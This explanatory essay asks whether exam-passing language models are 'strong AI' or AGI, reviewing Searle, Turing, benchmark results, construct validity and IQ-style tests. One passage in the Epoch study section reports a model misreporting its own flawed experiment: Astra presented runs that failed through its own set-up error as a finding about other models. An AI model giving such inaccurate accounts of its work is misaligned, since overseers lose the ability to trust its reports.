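# Does passing exams make a language model strong AI, and does the answer matter for the economy?

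## Two questions and two meanings of "strong AI"

A language model is a computer program that generates text using a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose settings come from training on examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. By 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Chinese Room Argument*, language models could write poems, college-level essays and computer programs, and could pass exams that screen people for graduate school and for professions such as law. People need understanding and intelligence to do these things. Whether a machine needs them too is an old dispute, often framed as whether the program is "strong AI".

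People often connect that question with a second one about jobs. If a program produces the right words without understanding them, lawyers, programmers and translators may seem to have less to fear from it. This inference assumes that a program must be strong AI before it can take over a large amount of paid work. But someone could deny that a model has a mind and still expect it to replace many office workers, or grant it a mind and expect little change in employment. The phrase "strong AI" adds to the confusion because it has two common meanings, one about minds and the other about abilities.

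### Searle's strong and weak AI

The meaning that concerns minds comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) contrasts two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. On the weak view, the computer is a powerful tool for stating hypotheses about the mind more precisely and testing them. On the strong view, an appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things and has other cognitive states. The strong view also holds that such programs explain human cognition.

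Searle had in mind a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, a human reader will answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer by drawing on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the machine understood the story and that its program showed how people understand such stories. Searle rejected both claims but had no objection to weak AI.

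Strong AI in this sense is the thesis that a computer can have mental states solely because it runs a certain program. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as a thinking machine. If engineers built a device with the same causal powers as a brain, and it understood Chinese, that would not support strong AI, because the understanding would come from the device's physical powers. Strictly, then, asking whether a language model "is strong AI" means asking whether a computer running it understands anything solely because it runs that program. If one program failed to produce understanding, the thesis could still be true, because a better program might succeed. Searle therefore aimed his Chinese Room thought experiment at all programs.

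Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI is about whether a machine really thinks, not how many kinds of task it can do. Many readers miss this because they take "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was built only to play chess, yet a believer in strong AI may hold that such a computer really does play intelligently. A defender of the weak view can accept that a much broader model drafts contracts, writes software and proves theorems without believing that it thinks.

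### Artificial general intelligence

Outside philosophy, most people who say "strong AI" now mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad ability at or above the human level. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces the term "AGI" to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who introduced it in 1997. It caught on in the 2000s, partly because it shifted attention from imitating people in conversation to competence across many domains. Deep Blue was not AGI, despite its impressive victory, because it could only play chess.

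AGI does not imply strong AI, because inferring a mind from a system's abilities requires a theory of what minds are. The usual candidate is functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, just as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. A functionalist who also thinks that these functions are computations can argue that a program with the right internal workings has mental states. Matching outputs would not be enough for most functionalists, who also care about what happens between input and output. Searle rejects functionalism, so for him no amount of ability is enough to show that a system has a mind.

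Strong AI also doesn't imply AGI. Suppose Schank's program had literally understood its restaurant stories just by running. Searle would have been wrong about the central claim of strong AI, even though the program couldn't hold a conversation about the weather. To get from strong AI to AGI, we would need a separate argument that a program that understands one subject will come to understand others.

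Some definitions of AGI refer directly to the economy. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, systems "generally smarter than humans". A system might meet the looser definition but not the charter's if it beat nearly everyone at reasoning but was too unreliable, or too confined to a screen, to outperform people at most jobs. Calling a model AGI in the charter's sense already asserts that it can do most paid work better than people, so the label can't be used as evidence for that claim. The charter's definition leaves open whether employers would actually use the model, at what price, and whether it has a mind.

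For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the partnership came to include a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the test changed. The charter's phrase was too vague for a contract. According to press reports from December 2024, a 2023 agreement had set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, which a modest but very popular product could in principle meet. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison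 interprets as the end of the clause. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was suggesting that the AGI era had begun and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The court dismissed the", tokens such as "case" and "appeal" get high probabilities and "banana" gets one close to zero. The software around the network picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. A long essay takes thousands of rounds. The model gives a text of n tokens the probability p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each factor is the probability of one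 token given all those before it. Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise this product for an enormous collection of existing text. Programmers don't enter the rules of grammar or contract law. The model picks up whatever helps it predict the text, whereas Schank's group had to supply its program with knowledge of restaurants.

Pre-training alone yields a program that continues documents. If it is given an exam question, it may well continue with another, because exam papers list one question after another. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of instructions followed well and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A computer can often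 do the checking in mathematics and programming, so developers can do a great deal of this training in those fields. Models trained this way generate long stretches of working before they give an answer. The working helps because each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so the model can use it much as a person uses notes on scratch paper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model of that name in September 2026, credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its makers and users intend).

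Tools extend what this process can do. Developers surround the model with software, called a harness, that treats certain outputs as commands to search the web, run a calculation or click a button on a screen. The harness carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model, which generates its next step. The industry uses "agent" for a system that repeats this loop until it finishes a job. The harness can greatly affect performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Astra scored 99.9% with an enhanced harness and below 70% with the standard one. Claims about what a model can do are therefore often about the model and its harness together. The common remark that these systems "just predict the next word" describes pre-training better than the later training, which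 rewards success at a task. It also doesn't explain what the network computes to make its predictions.

### Turing's substitute for "can machines think?"

The idea of judging a machine by its written answers is much older than language models. In a 1950 paper, the British mathematician Alan Turing raised the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaced it with a game. He argued that if the question's meaning depended on how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could answer it, which he considered absurd. In the original game, a man tries to pass for a woman in typed answers to an interrogator, while a woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the simpler version now known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine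 passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

The substitution gave researchers something they could observe, but it relied on the assumption that a machine able to pass the test deserves to be called intelligent. Searle disputes that assumption. His example is meant to show that two systems could both pass although only one of them understands. The same dispute applies to professional exams. An exam compares answers with a marking scheme instead of a person's conversation, but the examiner, like Turing's judge, sees only the answers.

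Much of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "understanding". One is a competence, the ability to use a concept correctly in varied and unfamiliar cases. A law student who understands the hearsay rule in this sense can apply it to facts that no textbook discusses, and a teacher can test this by asking. The other is a mental state, a grasp of what the symbols mean. Searle says he would lack this if he produced perfect Chinese answers by following rules about the shapes of characters he could not read. He allows that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understood English fully, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. He regards it as metaphor when people say that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature or that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He claims that the programmed computer, like the door, has no literal understanding.

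Understanding in this second sense need not be the same as consciousness, though Searle's later work links the two closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects this link could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog but understands no language.

### Four questions about one model

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient test case because several groups have examined it from different sides. To test whether it can pass a professional exam, researchers give it the exam under known conditions, have the answers marked, and check that the questions were not in its training data. According to Scientific American, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. For Astra, OpenAI advertises results on harder material, including a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath,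 a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Such results are easy to obtain and fairly easy to check, but each one measures performance on only one set of questions.

Judging whether Astra has broad ability requires many tests in many fields. Epoch AI, a research group, combines a large number of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored 166 on this scale, the highest of any model at that point, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 next at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. An average can hide a good deal of unevenness, and how even a model's scores must be for it to count as "general" depends on the definition, not on measurement.

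Whether a model understands, in the sense of having a certain mental state, is hard to judge from its successes and mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. This is evidence against Astra's competence, because a researcher with a firm grasp of the experiment would have suspected the set-up. It is almost no evidence about understanding as a mental state, since tired graduate students make the same mistake and we don't conclude that they have no minds. If Astra had caught the flaw, Searle could have replied that his argument already allows for correct output. Any evidence about mental states would have to rely on a theory of what those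 states consist in, and the two sides disagree about that theory.

The same study bears more directly on paid work. Hong and colleagues gave models tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers count this as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a colleague had submitted it. They had dropped one task, making basic charts, from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the successors to both models, which led the capabilities index but still fell short of the employee standard.

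The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures work by a different standard. It reports the share of freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an AI system's product at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%.

All of these figures measure what a model could do if given the job. Whether it replaces paid work also depends on what it costs, how long a person needs to check its output, and who is liable for its errors. Evidence of replacement comes from payrolls, wages and economic output. A firm might cut staff if a model meets 65% of its requirements and the remaining faults are quick to fix. Another might keep everyone despite a perfect score because the law requires a licensed person's signature.

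## What passing a professional exam shows

A licensing board can't watch every would-be lawyer handle two hundred cases. It asks two hundred questions instead and treats the answers as a sample of what the candidate can do. When a language model passes the same exam, it is tempting to conclude about the model what the board would conclude about a person. The argument has four steps:

1. The exam separates competent people from incompetent ones.
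2. It works because people who have the skills it tests usually have the skills it leaves out as well.
3. The model passes the exam.
4. So the model is competent at the profession's work.

The evidence in the first two steps is about people, so the conclusion follows only if language models with the tested skills also tend to have the untested ones.

People who pass a professional exam usually also have everyday knowledge that the exam doesn't test. A candidate who writes a good essay on negligence has normally spent years at law school and much longer living among other people. Examiners don't ask about things that everybody learns from such a life. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat an example from zoology. A biology test won't ask whether each animal is born, lives for a while and dies, because every student knows it, but nobody could run a barnyard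 without knowing it. A language model learns from text and training exercises, so it may lack knowledge that examiners would never think to test.

### Construct validity

Psychologists discuss this problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. The "construct" is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, depression or professional competence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. They judge validity by how well a score supports a particular claim. An exam can therefore support the claim that a person is ready to practise without supporting the same claim about a machine.

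The psychologist Samuel Messick identified two main ways a test score can misrepresent competence. The test may cover too little of the competence, as a bar exam does by leaving out client interviews. Or something other than competence, such as having seen the questions before, may affect the scores. Researchers have checked how much this matters in practice for human candidates. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) mention work that compared doctors' scores on the US licensing exam with their long-term professional success. Nobody has a comparable track record for language models.

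A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use this comparison to argue that a model's score on a human test need not mean what a person's score means. They want evaluators to check a condition called measurement invariance before comparing the two. Let ξ be a test-taker's true level of some trait and Xᵢ the score on question i. In a simple model of a test,

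Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is a constant for each question, λᵢ measures how strongly the score depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Invariance holds if test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the trait is legal competence and the question is about hearsay. Among people, λᵢ may be large because it takes legal training to answer well. A model that has absorbed thousands of worked hearsay problems might get the question right whatever its wider legal competence. Its λᵢ would then be near zero, and a correct answer would reveal little about the rest of its legal ability.

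If invariance fails, the model's pass can't count as the same evidence as a person's pass, but the model may still be competent.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4 made the argument from exams famous. OpenAI's own figure, announced at the model's launch in March 2023, placed it in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the exam's 400 points are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half are for essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4's reported score was 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing. The usual pass mark is 270.

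The claim about the top 10% has turned out to be poorly supported. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for its figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median candidate in Illinois scored about 264 in February, against about 282 in July. GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

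Even the July group includes many people retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average of about 287.6 based on published data. He used the New York pass rate to estimate the standard deviation as (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the point on a standard normal curve below which the share of people equals the share who failed the exam. GPT-4's score of 298 falls at about the 62nd percentile of this distribution.

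To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, he recalculated its ranking without anyone who scored below 270. His figures imply that about 30 of every 100 first-time candidates score below that mark and fail. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, including those 30, so it beat only 32 of the 70 who passed, or roughly 45%.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
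| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the bottom left figure, but the difference matters little. The choice of comparison group matters far more, and it should depend on the claim. Someone who says that GPT-4 was as good as a lawyer is comparing it with people who became lawyers. Among them, it was slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom in writing, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work.

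The written score may have been too high. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against 75.7% in the original test. For the essays, however, official graders use a detailed marking guide and first practise on 30 sample essays to make their standards consistent. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays reported no such guide or training, and compared its answers with sample "good" answers whose scores nobody knew. If they gave nine points too many, GPT-4 really placed around the 24th percentile among first-time candidates on the written part. It almost certainly still passed the exam, since it had 28 points to spare.

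The gap between the two halves also bears on whether a model's skills go together. The examiners scale both halves to have about the same average and spread, yet GPT-4 was at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the written half. People are uneven too, but anyone who predicted GPT-4's legal writing from its multiple-choice score would have expected too much, even though the exam tests both skills.

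### Results in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better, including on written answers. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, a qualification for investment professionals, has three levels of exam. The first uses separate multiple-choice questions, the second uses questions about case studies, and the third adds written answers. In early studies, ChatGPT failed the first two levels and GPT-4 passed only the first. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 980 mock questions to six reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. All six passed all three levels. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I and 92.0% on the written part of Level III, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II.

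The written result is the least reliable of these, because another language model did the marking, and such markers tend to favour long answers. The Level III questions also came from a test-preparation company rather than the CFA Institute. On Level II, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models made no mistakes in economics or quantitative methods but got 17% to 21% of the ethics questions wrong, though these percentages are rough because there were only 24 ethics questions at that level. One question described two analysts who built a portfolio model for their own use and showed it to their employer, who didn't need it. They then sold it to someone else and disclosed the sale. GPT-5 cited relevant professional standards and concluded that the analysts had violated them, but the official answer was that they hadn't. A firm that relied on the overall score would miss a weakness in an area where mistakes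 can be costly.

In Japan, the AI company LifePrompt gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking the 2026 entrance exams of the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University. Teachers from a large cram school marked the written answers. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reports that the model scored 503 out of 550 on Tokyo's science exam, where the best successful applicant to the medical track scored 453. It also beat the top scorers in law and medicine at Kyoto. Google's model scored 496 on the Tokyo science exam, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. Yet GPT-5.2 got only 25% on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history, which would be very unusual for a student with the highest total in the country.

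Law professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 eight of their final exams in spring 2025 and graded it on the same curve as their students. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that it earned three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D. The professors repeated the exercise a year later with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest reasoning model at the time. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports two A+s, a B+ and five other grades in the A range. Both models did well by law students' standards, but GPT-5.5 was not clearly better than o3, even though o3's two B+s and a B left clear room to improve. The professors saw a possible plateau but warned that it might be noise, and eight grades are too few to settle the question.

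Results in medicine are similar. On Brazil's 2026 national exam for medical education, GPT-5 answered 94.3% of questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9% (da Silva, Roeder and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*). Charcot, a specialised Brazilian system, reached 97.0%. On Spain's exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, the best score was 94.8% over 839 questions (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026, *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*). The models tested in Spain, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, were no longer the newest when the results were published in October 2026.

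### Have the models just memorised the answers?

The oldest objection to such results is contamination, which means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect recall rather than the reasoning examiners hoped to measure. The worry was well founded for GPT-4. It did very well on Codeforces programming contest problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told VentureBeat that GPT-4, given only a problem's title, could sometimes produce the link to the right contest. Some later studies of medical and other question sets also found heavy contamination, and lower scores once researchers rewrote the questions.

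A fresh exam is the obvious way to guard against memorised answers, and models now pass fresh exams. One question on the Brazilian exam is particularly good evidence against memorisation. All ten models in the main comparison chose the same answer every time, although it was wrong under the original answer key. The exam authority later changed the key, which made the models' answer correct. Models that had memorised the original key would not have chosen it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on the same exam.

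Rising scores and written answers are further evidence that the models do more than recall answers. On Japan's common entrance test, OpenAI's models scored 66 out of 100 in 2024, 91 in 2025 and 96.9 in 2026, according to Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*. On the University of Tokyo's mathematics exam for science applicants, OpenAI's score rose from 38 to a perfect 120 in one year, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). Leaked copies can't easily explain that jump, because the exam changes every year. Written answers are even harder to produce by recall alone, because the test-taker has to apply the law or the mathematics to new facts.

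These safeguards don't fully rule out prior exposure. Patel and colleagues used paywalled questions but couldn't rule out that paraphrased versions had appeared online. García-Hidalgo and colleagues warn that a recent exam date doesn't prove that the models had never seen similar material. But similar material is a weaker objection than leaked questions, because human candidates are also allowed to practise on past papers. However, fresh exams can't rule out that the model has practised the format far more than any person could, making it much better at exam questions than at anything else.

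A related criticism is that models respond to the surface of a question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that slight changes in phrasing could substantially change ChatGPT's performance on a business-school problem. Martínez measured a similar effect on the bar exam. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply told to answer the question, and 79.5% when given a tailored instruction and worked examples. On the same exam, that difference would move it from the 64th to the 87th percentile among first-time candidates. Human candidates also benefit from practice questions, but each has one score on exam day, while GPT-4's score depended on how the prompt was written.

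Current models seem steadier. da Silva and colleagues ran each model through the Brazilian exam five times, shuffling the questions and answer options for each run. No model in the main group had a standard deviation above about 1.5 percentage points, so they weren't relying on the position of the right answer, though the researchers didn't vary the wording of the questions. In Spain, García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested how well a test-taker with no medical knowledge could do using superficial clues. A simple program that used features such as the length of each option got 34.4% of the questions right, about the same as always choosing the longest option. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but far below 94.8%.

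### Strong candidates with unfamiliar weaknesses

Memorisation is therefore a poor explanation of the best recent scores. The model really passed the exam, but it may still lack the skills that examiners assume candidates have and don't test.

One test is whether models find the same questions hard as people do. If a model were simply a stronger candidate, its mistakes should fall mostly on questions that many people get wrong. For 828 questions, García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of 12 model set-ups that did so. The correlation was 0.40, on a scale where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation. It was weak partly because all 12 set-ups got 668 of the questions right, which left little variation to correlate. To account for this, the researchers simulated candidates who found the same questions hard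 as people did but were uniformly better, with results bunched at the top to the same degree. The simulation predicted a correlation of about 0.63, well above the real one.

The models were therefore not simply better versions of the human candidates, at least in the simplest sense of "better". They were particularly weak on questions with images, even when they received the image. The study covers one year's exams and models from two companies, with a single run of each set-up, so the exact figure could change. Experience with human candidates is a poor guide to where a model will fail if the model finds different questions difficult, though that difference doesn't make the model worse.

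Another approach is to look for links between different abilities across many models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A test labelled "reasoning" and one labelled "knowledge" often ranked the models about as similarly as two tests with the same label did. This casts doubt on the labels, but it gives some support to the argument from exams, because it suggests that models good at one kind of test tend to be good at others.

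This evidence is of limited help. To keep the work manageable, the researchers left out tests that need human graders or more than one exchange, and much professional work involves both human judgment and repeated exchanges. Rankings also don't show whether a model meets an absolute standard, since the best model at a task may still be too unreliable to do it for a client. Sühr and colleagues point out that scores may rise together simply because some models were trained with more computing power and data. Such models might be better at everything in a profession, or only at the kinds of task that appear in training.

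### What exams leave out

Professional exams omit much of the job by design. The Uniform Bar Exam covers general legal principles rather than the law of any one state, and it includes multiple-choice questions, which aren't part of a lawyer's work. Candidates sit it without books, while a model stores a compressed version of a vast amount of text, so part of what makes the exam hard for people is missing for the model.

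The Maryland results include a small, clear example of a skill that the exams omit. o3 received its B in administrative law because its training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a central precedent on how far courts should defer to government agencies, and it answered as if the case were still good law. A student who had earned A+s in other courses would have learned of the change in class. The professors called this problem fixable, and it is, because a model with access to current cases can look them up. But an exam for human students had no need to test whether candidates knew the current date. In another case, which Sühr and colleagues describe as a risk of "false certification", a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers who had cited fake cases generated by AI. Lawyers have a basic duty to check that the cases they cite exist, and a closed-book exam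 can't test whether they do.

Alaa and colleagues used medical records to test the link between exam and practice directly. For each question in MedQA, a benchmark made from US medical licensing questions, they found ten patients at a large academic hospital whose doctors had written the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, into the patients' plans. GPT-4's accuracy was 0.71 on the exam questions and 0.28 on the matching cases. Meta's Llama 3 did worse on the exam, at 0.54, but better on the cases, at 0.48.

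They also calculated the chance that a model would get a real case right if it had answered the matching exam question correctly. If the exam were a perfect guide, this figure would be close to 1. For GPT-4 it was 0.29, almost the same as its accuracy on all the cases, so answering a question correctly gave almost no information about whether it would get a real case of the same condition right.

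Some of that gap came from how the experiment was done. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which lowered its score without showing that it lacked the knowledge. The matching was also crude, because two patients with the same diagnosis may present very different problems. And the researchers didn't give doctors the same task, so it isn't clear what a good score would be. The models are now several generations old, so the figures shouldn't be used to judge current systems. The reasons for the gap are less dated. Exam questions list possible answers and include little beyond what is needed to choose one, while hospital notes have no such list and are full of irrelevant detail.

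Few benchmarks have had even this much checking. Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team with 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, most from the few years up to 2024. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so some reported wins could be due to chance. About 38% drew on human exams or other existing material, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

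Exams reused to test models keep design choices made for human candidates. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that work out neatly. A model's score on it doesn't show how well the model would handle the awkward numbers in a company's accounts. The review's coverage ends before many of the newer tests built from paid work came out, such as the Remote Labor Index, which measure professional output more directly.

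An exam pass is still useful to an employer because it shows that the model can do the tasks on the exam, and some paid work is very similar, such as writing a clear answer to a client's question about a standard tax rule. To infer more than that, someone has to show that models with higher exam scores also do better on the job. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run this check on their own patient records and publish only the results, which would protect patients' privacy. Such checks are difficult because developers replace their models every few months, often before anyone has finished testing the last one, whereas researchers could follow doctors for years to see whether licensing scores predicted good careers.

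## IQ scores, general intelligence and learning something new

A professional exam tests readiness for one kind of work. Psychologists also use broader tests, such as IQ tests, to predict how well someone will handle mental tasks in general, including ones that person has never practised. If these tests worked as well on language models, an employer could learn a lot about a model without testing it for each job. News stories about new models often report their IQ scores.

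### What an IQ score means

An IQ score is a rank within a population. The makers of a test first give it to a large sample of people, called the norm group. They then fix the scale so that this group's average is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 15. Someone with a raw score of x gets roughly

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the norm group's raw scores. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average, and only about 2.3% of people reach it. The scale doesn't measure amounts of intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't half as intelligent again as a person with 100. That person has done better than about 99.96% of the norm group.

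TrackingAI, an independent website, gives language models two IQ-style tests. One is Mensa Norway's public test, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 in spring 2026, compared with 136 for the company's o3 a year earlier, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. The public test's questions may have been in the models' training data, so TrackingAI also uses a set of questions that it keeps unpublished. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on that set and became the first model to pass 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130.

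If the unpublished test's scale is sound, GPT-5.6 solves this kind of puzzle as well as the top 1% of people. Few employers need anyone to solve such puzzles. They care about IQ because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that look quite different, as the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews evidence that this pattern holds across many populations and sets of tests. Psychologists summarise it with a single general factor, g, which helps to predict people's education, job performance and health. A puzzle score therefore helps to predict how well someone might do at accountancy, but only because abilities are correlated in people, and they might be correlated differently in models.

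### Is there a general factor in models?

Researchers can look for a general factor in language models by treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, then find the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. With K benchmarks, this sum explains λ₁/K of the variance, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For five benchmarks, the share ranges from 20% if they are unrelated to 100% if they all rank the models identically. In human testing, it is typically 40% to 60%.

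Krakauer put the general factor's share at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Part of that reflects progress over time, since newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, but the share was still 77% after he removed the trend. Larger samples give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found 65.6%.

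So a model that does well on one popular benchmark will probably do well on the next. This is useful, but it doesn't show that any model has general intelligence. A general factor describes differences between test-takers, not how much any of them can do. Chess programs would probably show one too, because the programs that play the best openings tend to play the best endgames, even though they can't do tasks unrelated to chess, such as writing a letter.

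The cause of the correlations is also uncertain. Psychologists disagree about whether g in people is a single capacity or the result of different tests drawing on overlapping skills. Models also improve at different tasks together because they learn from much the same text and their developers work to raise scores on the same benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats the similarity to human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because the models' results looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to reason about new material.

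The general factor may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for long reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so this is a hint at most. One would expect such a fall if developers had begun to improve some abilities faster than others.

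### Three ways to define general intelligence

Most AI researchers define general intelligence by what a system can do rather than by correlations. They usually require both breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning real competence in each. A pocket calculator, for example, has depth but not breadth. There is no natural boundary between general and narrow systems, so the definitions differ mainly in where they set one and whom they compare the system with.

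Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a "competent" AGI on this scale as one that does as well as the median skilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging its own work. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled people, and a superintelligent system beats everyone. This standard is far more demanding than an IQ score because it compares systems with skilled people rather than the general public. It is also closer to what employers care about, since a firm hiring an accountant looks for someone with accounting skills. A 2025 update of the scale placed existing systems below "competent", at "emerging" AGI.

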